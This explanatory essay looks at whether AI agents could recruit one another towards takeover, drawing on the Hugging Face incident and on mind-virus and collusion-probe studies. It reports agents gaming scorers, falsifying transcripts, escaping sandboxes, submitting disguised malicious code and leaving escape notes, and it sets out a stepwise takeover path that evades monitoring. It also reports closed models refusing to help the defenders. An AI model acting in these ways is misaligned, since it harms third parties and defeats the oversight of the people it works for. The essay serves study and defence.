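*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes making deals with schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against their developers while appearing to cooperate. Its hypothetical example is a company in 2028 whose current model has automated software engineering. The company's safety team can't tell whether that model is scheming, and a more powerful model is on the way. In Shlegeris's summary of the post, an AI that could take over probably wouldn't want a deal, but an early schemer without a reasonable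 chance of taking over might have no better option. It could then be worth paying the schemer to reveal its misalignment and cooperate.

The old model's coming replacement by a new one would strengthen the humans' position. If the new model had different aims, the old one might gain nothing from a takeover that the new one led. The old model could therefore prefer a modest but dependable reward from humans, and its knowledge of scheming might help its developers with its successor.

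Rewards for informers would also make agents less willing to join a plan. In the coordination game, an agent that stays out gets nothing. Suppose it could get a payoff of 0.2 by informing. With c = 0.7, the agent would need to be 90% confident of success before it joined, instead of 70%, and the highest success threshold at which agents would join would fall from 30% to 10%. These figures don't include the harm that the reports would do to the plan.

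To break up cartels, competition authorities often let the first member to confess escape punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A similar offer may work less well on copies of one AI model. If they all reason alike, an offer that fails to tempt one may fail to tempt any. But if it does tempt them, the whole group could collapse at once.

Paying for confessions gives agents a reason to invent them. Suppose one agent in 100 knows about a real plot and half of these agents report it, while one in 100 of the others makes up a plot to collect the reward. About two-thirds of the reports would then be false. A comment on the proposal suggests paying an AI something for admitting it is misaligned and more for providing compelling evidence, since an admission alone would not convince sceptics. It adds that developers could treat a model's willingness to accept a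 deal as evidence of scheming, and use this to study how to make scheming less likely. But a model that expected this might refuse the deal.

In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research argues that AI systems only need to act as if they can make deals, so humans might be able to bargain with them even though they might not really want anything. Humans would still have to find out what a system would accept. A model with a single overriding aim might turn down anything that did not serve it, whereas a model that gets most of what it wants from limited resources could be satisfied with a small offer. Other AI systems could also win over the second kind of model more easily with offers of their own.

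### Whether an AI could believe the offer

An AI has good reasons to doubt a human promise. It generally can't own property or sue, and its developer controls what it sees and can delete it. Developers also routinely test models in fictional situations, so a genuine offer might look just like another test. Stastny and colleagues call credible commitments a fundamental bottleneck.

These doubts can make a generous offer almost worthless. If an agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that humans will deliver the reward of 0.2, the reward is worth 0.02 to it. The offer then lowers the highest threshold at which agents would join only from 30% to 28%.

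Developers' ability to reset a model also makes bargaining with it harder. A comment on Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) points out that humans can wipe an AI's memory and repeat a conversation. They could find out which offer makes the model talk, learn what it knows and then start again with a copy that remembers nothing. A model that understood this might doubt that anyone would reward it. A reply in the same discussion suggests that humans could give the AI some things it wants immediately and promise to help it later with whatever harmless long-term aims it has. The AI would still need some guarantee that they would keep the promise.

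One way to guarantee promises to AI systems would be to give them legal rights, so that they could hold developers to their contracts. Another is a charitable trust or foundation that exists to keep those promises. An AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company that built it, and humans could sue trustees who betrayed its purpose. If the foundation had existed for some time, models might also learn about its record from their training data. An AI that doubted the courts would rule in its favour might prefer to rely on particular people with a reputation for keeping their word. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes an arrangement closer to this last option.

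Full legal rights would require governments to act. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead concentrates on deals that a small group of developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start, on the grounds that there may be little political will for anything larger. Davidson similarly thought that a few people could make a credible offer without all of humanity agreeing to it. But Finnveden pointed out that a few individuals would struggle to give AI systems rights that others could not later reverse. A small group could therefore promise money more easily than lasting rights.

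The agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably not have needed either. Most of them were trying to pass a test, and many had tasks that they believed were impossible. Getting credit for honestly saying so might have appealed to them as much as what the board offered. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Rewarding these responses is a much easier promise to keep than giving models a share of the future, and a model can learn from experience that its developer keeps it.

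## Whether the evidence extends from cheating to takeover

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and nobody has caught AI systems recruiting one another for anything as large as a takeover. In the closest experiments, researchers plant the idea of a takeover in one agent and record whether others adopt it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these experiments, run at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on.

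### Planting the idea of AI supremacy

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. Five had ordinary instructions and a list of programming tasks. The sixth had a prompt that gave it a belief and the drive to spread it, and it could only send messages to the others. Each agent ran for 30 turns. At the end, the five ordinary agents received a warning that they were about to lose their memory, and had one last turn to write down what was important to them. Another model scored these notes from 0 to 3 for how strongly they promoted the belief. The researchers counted an agent as "infected" only if its notes scored 3.

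They tested four kinds of belief: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country, and AI supremacy, which meant that AI systems should be freed and should dominate humans. To find prompts that spread well, they had the model Kimi K2.5 rewrite a pool of candidates for about nine generations, keeping the most successful each time. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to create mind viruses.

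Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign beliefs generally did spread among agents running those last three models. All the beliefs spread much less when the infected agent could message only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents that had started with ordinary instructions dropped their coding work, and one asked what the first stage of the liberation was. They explored the network, wrote manifestos into shared files and created scripts to keep the message in place. One agent also sent a command to the cloud service hosting the experiment, but this happened in only 1 of 20 runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that truly harmful actions were rare and that attempts to make the message persist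 were much more common.

Agents infected with AI supremacy or with a belief in one country's dominance also schemed against agents that had not joined them. They discussed converting or "purging" these holdouts, which the researchers call "pretty common" both in conversations that the original carrier started and in those between agents that had all started clean. One group declared a teammate hostile and planned to lock it out of the code. An agent promoting Chinese dominance announced that the network was 83% pure, meaning that one of the six agents had not joined. The scheming therefore extended beyond AI supremacy, and it targeted other agents rather than people.

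So an agent that can only send messages can sometimes turn a whole team towards an aim like takeover. The tests don't show whether agents would arrive at such an aim on their own, because the researchers supplied it and refined the wording over successive generations. The agents also started in an almost empty workspace, with no long-running job to defend. Most of the tests used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers chose partly because they were relatively easy to infect.

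The agents also may not have taken any of this seriously. Their notes read like science fiction, full of sovereign networks, nodes and resonance. When the researchers had a model remove these themes from the original prompts, the beliefs usually spread less well, and the harmful ones showed the largest drop. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the style may make a harmful idea more palatable. It may also prompt the agents to play a part. An agent playing a part can still wreck a coding project, as some of these did, but its behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary office work, such as handling invoices and bug reports.

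### What happens to an idea as it spreads

A second set of experiments tested whether a mind virus could spread through a large, loosely connected network. Two agents exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The newly infected agent then lost its memory of the conversation, keeping only its files, and met a fresh agent.

If each infected agent meets k new agents and passes the virus on with probability p at each meeting, the number of new infections is multiplied by pk at every step, so the virus grows if k is greater than 1/p. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured p for viruses that asked agents to carry out a particular action. They found that p was 55% when an agent had saved the message in the file that defined its character and goals, and 17% when it had saved the message elsewhere. The virus would grow if each infected agent met two new agents in the first case, or about six in the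 second.

Some of these actions were harmful, such as deleting a user's files or running an unknown program. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents passed them on, even though none of the harmful ideologies spread among them. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy, was about as susceptible to the harmful actions as Haiku. The explanation that came with the request probably made the difference. For example, agents that received the file-deleting virus read that they were tidying a shared computer after its previous user. A recruiter would probably do better with these models by describing each step as maintenance than by announcing a plan for AI supremacy. Its recruits would then not have to share its aim or even know about it.

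Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both. Even when the researchers made it the first carrier, it deleted the message from its own file and warned the other agent. Capability doesn't fully explain such differences between models, since GPT-5.4 was a strong model but was still susceptible.

Ideologies often changed as they spread. One message about AI supremacy began with the claim that humans have the authority to set goals but AI is better at achieving them. Several meetings later, an agent carrying the message reported being idle and waiting for humans to define some goals. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on Linux. In these cases the virus spread as well as before but lost most of its content, partly because each agent reworded the message and made it more acceptable. The researchers also found versions that kept their ideology over ten meetings, mostly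 because they included instructions to copy the text exactly.

The agents' commitment to the viruses was often shallow. When the researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions, the harmful actions stopped spreading. They then tried more than 150 new messages against Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning, and none got beyond the first recruit. Some of the warned agents even persuaded the agents trying to recruit them to delete the message. If a paragraph of text can reverse an agent's commitment, the agent had probably not acquired a lasting aim.

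### Who was behind the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Some posts soon drew attention for calling for revolt or for private channels hidden from humans. They looked like attempts at recruitment outside any laboratory, but people could tell their agents what to post, and one person could run many accounts.

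Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook posts up to 18 March for attempts to spread a mind virus. They removed posts about a cryptocurrency token that spammers had promoted, which halved the collection to about 700,000. A keyword search narrowed these to 35,000, and a language model classified about 2,000 of them, by roughly 400 authors, as real attempts. The researchers then looked for other posts that shared links, phrases or general content with these attempts.

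In almost every case, one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts. The most prominent example was an invitation to a forum called m/askmoltys, with instructions to copy the invitation into every later post. Seven accounts posted it at such regular, matching intervals that one person was probably running them all. Some other agents who read these accounts' posts copied the invitation, but it spread no further, and nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did.

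The one partial exception was a self-declared religion called Crustafarianism. Activity continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but the religion had also become popular among people, so it may have spread partly through the agents' owners. Fewer than ten of the posts containing its installation command came from other agents.

The researchers conclude that a large part of the seemingly spontaneous behaviour on Moltbook came from people using bots, and they cite a separate study that reached a similar view. Neither conclusion gives the share of calls for revolt that people wrote or prompted. Some agents may well have written such posts unprompted, but that would not be very informative, because a model trained on a lot of science fiction can easily write a call to arms. It would be much more worrying if other agents had acted on one, but the search found no sign of agents passing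 anything along a chain.

The team also built its own small version of Moltbook and failed to evolve a virus that could spread there by persuasion alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network than of direct messages, and the message got lost among unrelated posts. On the Artifactory board, by contrast, agents responded to strangers within minutes, most likely because the strangers were offering help with a problem the agents already had.

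### Cotra's case that the incident was more than halfway to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, drew a much more alarming conclusion in August 2026. In an essay on what had surprised her, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. She was judging how much of the distance the agents had covered between the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier and a takeover, not how likely a takeover was.

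Cotra measures the distance along several dimensions, including scale, cooperation, the ambition of the agents' goals and how long they pursued them. Scale had gone from single agents to more than a thousand, and some agents were willing to risk their own tasks to cooperate. In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra says that a year earlier a typical cheat, such as editing the tests that a program had to pass, took minutes. The most ambitious cases in METR's report on early 2026 took hours. In one, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks and tried to hack into METR to restore it. The agents on the board worked on their projects for days and seemed willing to continue for weeks.

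The last dimension is deceptiveness. Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record, and they think the true figure is higher.

Cotra argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, meaning AI agents that run inside an organisation's computers without its knowledge or control. News headlines use "rogue" more broadly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a BBC article saying that OpenAI's AI "went rogue", but OpenAI had launched these agents itself, and each had a budget that limited how long it could run. In a rogue deployment, the agents could decide how many copies to run and what to tell them.

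The budgets are central to her explanation of why agents would want this. If the agents on the board could have started new agents at will, they would not have needed volunteers, and could have created a workforce whose only job was to help them cheat. Cotra thinks they would probably have done so if one of them had found an easy way and posted it. The agents would not need to want power over people at this stage.

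She then describes a path to takeover. A group of perhaps a hundred to ten thousand rogue agents uses a small part of an AI company's computing power and interferes with the systems that might detect it. Every few weeks the company finishes training a new model, and the rogue agents try to recruit it, either by contacting it or by tampering with its training data. Meanwhile, the company gives these models more and more of its work, until the group in effect controls both the company and the development of its next systems. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same models, which would give the group a way to seize power by force.

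Cotra forecast that agents would probably be capable of the first step toward a takeover within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Some readers mistook this for a prediction that a takeover would happen by then.

### How close agents have come to a rogue deployment

METR had studied the first step before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* covered the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against serious efforts to shut them down.

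In July, agents came closer. Patel quotes Hugging Face's account, which describes a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines that would have survived if the company had only deleted its parts. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. According to OpenAI's report, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July. Patel argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out a persistent deployment there, or even theft of the model's weights. He doubts that either happened, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. This is only moderately reassuring, since a deployment meant to stay hidden might not have obvious consequences.

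The agents that got into the cluster did not behave as if they were trying to stay. As Cotra understands it, they became very "loud" as soon as they had administrator access, which alerted OpenAI's security staff, who quickly shut them down. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes a Reuters report of a more deliberate case, in which an agent left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape the company's restrictions. One of Reuters' sources also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

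A better-hidden group might be hard to find. Cotra points out that AI agents make so many ordinary mistakes that an investigator would not suspect sabotage on seeing another. In one case from her own investigation, an agent inside Hugging Face had submitted a malicious change to private code with a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that summarised this for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the change was malicious. When they asked a second agent to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either agent was deliberately covering for the attacker, but they would have had trouble telling.

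Suppose agents would have to complete five steps to take over: establish a foothold, keep it hidden, win over later models, gain control of the company as it comes to depend on the agents, and use that control to gain power over everyone else. If each step had a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous one had, the chance of completing all five would be 3%. It would be 33% if each step had an 80% chance, and 59% if each had a 90% chance. An incident can therefore be more than halfway to takeover in Cotra's sense while takeover remains unlikely. However, the steps are far from independent, because agents that had taken over a company's monitoring would find most of the later steps easier.

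Patel expects the automation of AI research to get fully under way only in the 2030s, which would give people years to notice a hidden group of AI systems. Cotra agrees that more time would help, but thinks such a group could wait, and that each new model it recruited would make it harder to remove.

### Whether the agents were only cheating

The most common reply is that these agents only wanted a good score. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog accepts that the route from score-seeking to takeover is a "coherent threat model" but says it is "not a conclusion established by this incident". The commenter adds that even score-seeking is an interpretation of what the agents did rather than a directly observed motive.

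There is good evidence that the agents' interests were narrow. PHASEONE[big], the board's main coordinator, sent agents into Hugging Face partly because it hoped the company's systems were connected to its own task. The agents found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget. Still, an agent that wanted power for its own sake would have valued access to another company's production servers.

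But an agent with a narrow aim can still have reason to do drastic things. If it cares only about passing one task, it should choose a drastic plan whenever the plan gives it a better chance of passing than its present method does. Hardly any drastic plan is worth trying if the present method has a 90% chance of working, but if that chance is 1%, a plan with a 2% chance is an improvement. Many agents on the board had roughly that little chance of passing, or thought they did, because their tasks were impossible or they expected the scorer to reject their flags.

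This is why the impossible tasks matter so much to the dispute. If they caused the attack, developers could prevent most such behaviour by checking their tests more carefully, but that would not be enough, because people also ask for impossible things in ordinary work. Cotra sees clearer evidence that impossibility mattered than that hacking as a subject did, although she does not rule the subject out. She mentions a biology task reported by OpenAI in which a tool was missing and the agent also broke out and cheated. The obvious experiment would be to give the same model different kinds of impossible task, but nobody can run it while OpenAI keeps the main model locked away.

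Some critics object to describing the agents as conspirators. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argues that this language distracts from serious technical blunders, such as a leaky sandbox, and even earns OpenAI admiration. She thinks the company needs a better reward function, the formula that determines what a model's training reinforces. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* similarly blames the way OpenAI managed its agents, and warns that inflated claims can obscure how AI is changing security threats.

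Both are right that ordinary precautions would have helped. Wijk and colleagues think that OpenAI's usual filters against hacking, which it had turned off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is therefore better evidence about what can happen inside AI companies, which sometimes have reasons to turn such filters off, than about what the same models would do when customers use them. Cotra's path begins inside those companies. She would also agree with Dooms about the cause, since she too attributes the behaviour to training. She argues that it makes sense to talk about the agents' goals because they formed detailed theories about the scorer, tested them and kept backup plans. A better reward function might well remove those goals, but nobody has yet shown how to write one that does so reliably.

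The agents may also have believed that their peers' requests were legitimate instructions. If so, their cooperation is weaker evidence of what they wanted. That would not make a rogue deployment much safer, though, because the agents running it could write the instructions. In the mind virus experiments, too, agents with ordinary jobs carried out orders from a teammate that had no authority over them.

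### Whether the agents would have deceived people

The agents barely thought about humans, which Cotra considers one of the most comforting facts about the incident. When they discussed altering their transcripts, the reason they gave was always to fool the automated scorer. On 13 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out, one agent concluded that a service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. The agent does not seem to have considered that a person had noticed the attack and was trying to stop it.

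She doubts this would last. The same models can give advice about a difficult parent, so they understand people well enough to deceive them. She thinks the agents would have worked just as hard on fooling people if the ExploitGym paper had described people checking the transcripts, as METR's staff do in their own tests. They might have read employees' messages for signs of suspicion and told one another to keep quiet. The malicious change to Hugging Face's code partly supports her view, because an agent expected someone to read the description and disguised it.

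However, deceiving a company's staff for months would be much harder than disguising one description. The agents failed to work out a scorer's fixed procedure in five days, and people can also change their minds, compare notes and switch things off. The agents didn't foresee even an obvious reaction by Hugging Face. This may be because they weren't interested, as Cotra believes, or because they are bad at predicting such reactions. We can't tell which from the July evidence, because the agents had little reason to try.

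A related argument is that the incident is reassuring because it did so little harm. The economist Tyler Cowen found it partly reassuring, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared this to learning that you have cancer and taking comfort because the first cough was mild. He argued that a mild first symptom mainly shows that the danger is real. His comparison works well for hacking, where the damage a serious attack can do is well known. It works less well for takeover, because doctors have seen many cases of untreated cancer and know how it develops, but nobody has seen how a group of cheating agents develops over several years.

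Others hope that AI systems would protect people from rogue ones. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the incident tested this idea and that it "came up short". But the incident was a weak test, because no capable AI system was defending Hugging Face while the attack was under way. According to Alexander, the company asked leading closed models for help, but they refused because their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack. It then used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, which explained some technical details after the fact but did not identify the attacker. This shows that companies were worryingly unprepared, but it is little evidence of what a capable AI defender could have done.

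### From wider means to wider aims

Cotra's path combines two changes that are easy to confuse. In the first, agents that want to pass a test look for more powerful ways to pass it. In the second, they come to want something unrelated to any test.

The first change looks small, and the agents on the board had already begun to make it. They worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general. One agent found login details for a cloud computing service, noted that nothing on the board prohibited using them outside Hugging Face, and considered itself free to see what they gave access to. Training had probably rewarded some of the agents' habits, such as using message boards and probing their sandboxes, but Cotra points out that it could not have rewarded the whole attack. The agents had combined familiar skills into a plan that was new to them.

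The second change requires more, but Cotra suggests that it could happen gradually, through a kind of evolution. A rogue deployment created to help with ExploitGym could continue after ExploitGym ended. Its agents would keep passing instructions to newcomers, and the instructions that kept the deployment running would tend to survive, whatever its original purpose. The chain experiments offer some support for this, because agents often kept trying to spread ideas after the original idea had disappeared. But the ideas also tended to become milder as agents retold them, which counts against the most frightening version of this scenario. A hidden deployment might select for different things, such as caution around people, but no one has run an experiment long enough to find out.

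A project can outlive the agents that started it. By Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, the later agents that found the old board on 19 July eventually loaded the easier targets that their predecessors had created. Agents that gave up their own tasks for an experiment also wanted something to happen after they had stopped running, but what they wanted was for their successors to get a passing score. This goes only part of the way towards the kind of long-term aim that Carlsmith thinks an AI would need before it had a reason to seek power.

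A sufficiently capable agent that wants passing scores might try to take over so that people could never revoke them. This depends on whether it cares about keeping its score after the test is over or only about getting it. If it only cares about getting the score, controlling the scorer would seem to be enough, because it could then give itself any score it liked and would gain nothing more from a takeover. The agents in July never had to choose between stopping at the scorer and going further. They had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and a large share of them stopped running on 12 July, probably before they had submitted anything.

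## How developers can prevent and detect recruitment between agents

A developer can interfere with a group of agents without knowing the group's ultimate goal. Agents need contact, shared information and recruits whether they plan to cheat on a test or take over a company, so the same measures hinder both. Measures that work before the agents have met prevent the most harm, but they are also the least selective, because they block useful teamwork too.

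### Keeping agents apart

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached both the internet and one another through the same software server, so one weak service was enough to break their isolation. OpenAI's main response was to stop relying on any single barrier. According to OpenAI's technical report, high-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates programs from the real computer it runs on. Two independent sets of network controls restrict what each virtual machine can reach. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

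In October, OpenAI went further and cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training, as Campbell reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new defences. These agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate across isolated tasks. Such tests can help a developer find weaknesses before its agents use them to break into another company, but they can't prove that no channels are left.

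In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff, and release to customers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, and a research job's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

All this has slowed OpenAI down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other research jobs were waiting for staff to move them to the new environment. Training offline presumably also makes it harder to teach models to use the live web, which customers want them to do.

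Isolating agents from one another is much more practical in tests than in the workplace. Agents that work for a company share code, documents and email because their human colleagues do, and they would lose most of their usefulness without them. For deployed agents, it is more realistic to limit how far information can spread.

### Limiting what agents can pool

When agents have to share a service, a developer can give each small group its own copy. If 1,200 agents can all reach one another, there are about 719,000 pairs that can communicate. Dividing the agents into 40 groups of 30 cuts that to 17,400, and a stolen password that one agent posts can reach 29 others instead of 1,199. The developer then has 40 servers to maintain, and the division fails if agents learn to break from one server into another.

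Developers can also delete what agents have written after each run. This would have stopped the agents that found their predecessors' credentials and code in July, but it also destroys the evidence of what the agents were doing. When OpenAI took its compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage, which is better than wiping everything. Credentials need the same attention as messages, because an expired password is useless to whoever finds it. OpenAI says its research environment now has fewer standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody is using them.

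None of this removes a learned habit of looking for other agents, so some instances may eventually find a place the developer overlooked.

### Teaching agents to turn recruiters down

Some developers have written rules against collusion. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, includes a rule against colluding with other AIs, including copies of the same model. Covering copies matters because nearly all the recruiters and recruits on the board were instances of one model. A written rule is easy to produce and gives the developer something definite to train and test for, but it may not do much on its own. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Syrnikov and others in which prohibitions alone did not prevent collusion when agents were under pressure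 to optimise a result.

One reason is that training can reward agents for breaking the rule. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding. A model that has many experiences like this learns to treat limits as obstacles. OpenAI is now adding reward models (models that score behaviour during training) to more of its training to discourage unsafe conduct. These can only discourage conduct they recognise. OpenAI also admits that, because its training runs are so large, it struggles to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

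Instructions given to a model at the time of use can help a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The comparison changed both, so it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave too many willing agents in a large group. If half of 10,000 agents would otherwise have taken part, 50 still would, and any one of them could post a stolen password.

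Developers could also teach agents that a request from another agent carries no authority of its own. OpenAI plans more training to make its agents resist manipulation over "non-verified channels", which would include a message hidden in a folder name. An agent could learn to accept work that arrives through the official collaboration tool and to treat anything else as information at most. This should have few drawbacks, because legitimate teams of agents would still be able to work together through that tool.

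But it would not have helped the analyst in Irregular's simulated company, because the demand for a break-in came through the proper channel from the lead agent, its real superior. An agent also has to judge whether a request falls within what the user wanted. This is harder, and an agent that is too cautious will keep stopping to ask permission.

### Giving agents a way to report

No agent on the board alerted a human, and some that considered it saw no way to do so. The obvious remedy is to give agents a tool for messaging the developer's staff and train them when to use it. The tool should not let agents read one another's reports, because they could then use it as another message board. Reporting also shouldn't lower an agent's score.

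Such a tool could work even if few agents used it. If a recruiting message reaches 300 agents and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, staff can expect about three reports. These would be hard to notice if 20,000 other agents were running and one in 200 reported something harmless by mistake, because staff would also receive 100 false alarms. But the three real reports would be about the same message, so software that grouped reports by subject could bring them to the top of the list.

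However, copies of one model might all fail to report recruitment attempts. A developer could test for this by planting fake recruiting messages and counting how many the agents report. OpenAI is already adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems, though it describes them as a way to detect intruders, not as a test of whether agents report recruitment. But a model that learns to expect planted messages may report only the ones that look like tests.

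### Reading what a model writes and what it computes

If agents neither refuse recruitment nor report it, the developer has to detect it, and the simplest way is to read the agents' reasoning. The agents in July were very open about their plans, including plans to deceive the scorer, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI built that monitoring knowing what to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well it would catch something new. Monitoring may also stop working if models are punished in training for what it finds, because they could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning.

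It is also possible to look at the model's internal activity. As a language model reads and writes, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change as they pass through the model's layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and produces a score:

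score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, and researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, such as cases with and without collusion. If a new score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alarm. Because the score is computed from activations rather than from the text itself, the probe might catch collusion that looks innocent in writing. It requires access to the model's internals, which an outside company that rents the model usually lacks.

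OpenAI runs classifiers of this general kind on all the text that its monitored models produce. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to slower and more capable AI investigators, which look at the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

### Probes that compare several agents

Collusion involves a group, so a monitor that looks at each agent separately may miss it. Rose and colleagues trained probes on individual agents and then combined the probes' scores. They used four openly available models and 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents had to choose between two options. In half the runs, some agents had instructions to collude and agreed in a private channel to steer the vote towards a bad option. In the other half, all four agents were honest.

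One method combines the scores by taking the highest. Another, designed for two colluders among four agents, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, since the colluders should score higher than the other two. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. The researchers tried five methods, and none was best in every case. They argue that this is to be expected because the best test depends on how many agents are colluding and how strong the signal is, and an overseer knows neither in advance.

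The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On committee scenarios from subject areas left out of training, AUROC was 1.00 for every model. The probes were then tested, without further training, on a very different task, a blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly shared a card count through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00, whereas a Claude Sonnet model that read the conversation, given some examples, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

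The probes did less well on a set of 72 runs involving sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation, slanted news and similar schemes. With one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a threshold that should wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. This estimate is rough because only 36 of the runs were honest.

It would also produce far too many false alarms if collusion were rare. Among 100,000 runs of which 100 involved collusion, it would catch 38 and wrongly flag 999, so about one alarm in 27 would be real. Rose and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over several interactions, but they leave a large test to later work.

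In all these experiments, the colluding agents had been told to collude. The agents on the board had not, so the most relevant test used a setting in which bad cooperation arises without instructions. Two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug kept them from sending enough text to do it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The best detection method scored only 0.73, another scored 0.64, and the remaining three did no better than guessing. Reading the transcripts would not have helped much either, because only two of the 229 cases included any reasoning that mentioned the collusion. Some of these agents may have been careless rather than colluding. Still, a probe trained on agents playing conspirators may have learned to recognise the role-play, which would be of little use against agents that start cooperating without being told to.

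### Probes that catch an agent giving in

Raghav (2026) studied recruitment more directly in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. One agent held a secret, such as a password for publishing software, and had a rule never to share it. A second agent, which needed the secret, asked for it openly in a team channel for up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then shared it. In the first set, Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of 152 episodes and gpt-oss-20b in 146 of 238. Neither model leaked it when the other agent asked only about ordinary work.

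A probe read the first agent's activations just before each response. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, it caught 31 of the 38 responses that leaked the secret (82%), while flagging 5.5% of responses in episodes where the agent never gave in. A commercial text monitor not trained on the task caught 26% with a similar false alarm rate.

The warning came very late. The table gives the AUROC for the same kind of probe at different distances from the leak, tested on scenarios left out of its training. Each comparison is between responses from the same scenario and round.

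| What the probe had to predict | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| This response will leak the secret | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| The next response will leak it | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A leak will come in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| A leak will come at some point | 0.53 | 0.61 |

An overseer using this probe could stop an agent at the last moment, but could not tell which agents were gradually being won over. Stopping an agent at every alarm would also be disruptive, because 59% of the episodes without a leak had at least one false alarm. These episodes typically contained 23 responses, so even a small error rate per response adds up. A higher threshold reduced the share with false alarms to about 5%, but caught only 26% of the episodes that leaked. Raghav therefore recommends sending a response for review when it passes the lower threshold and halting the agent when it passes the higher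 one.

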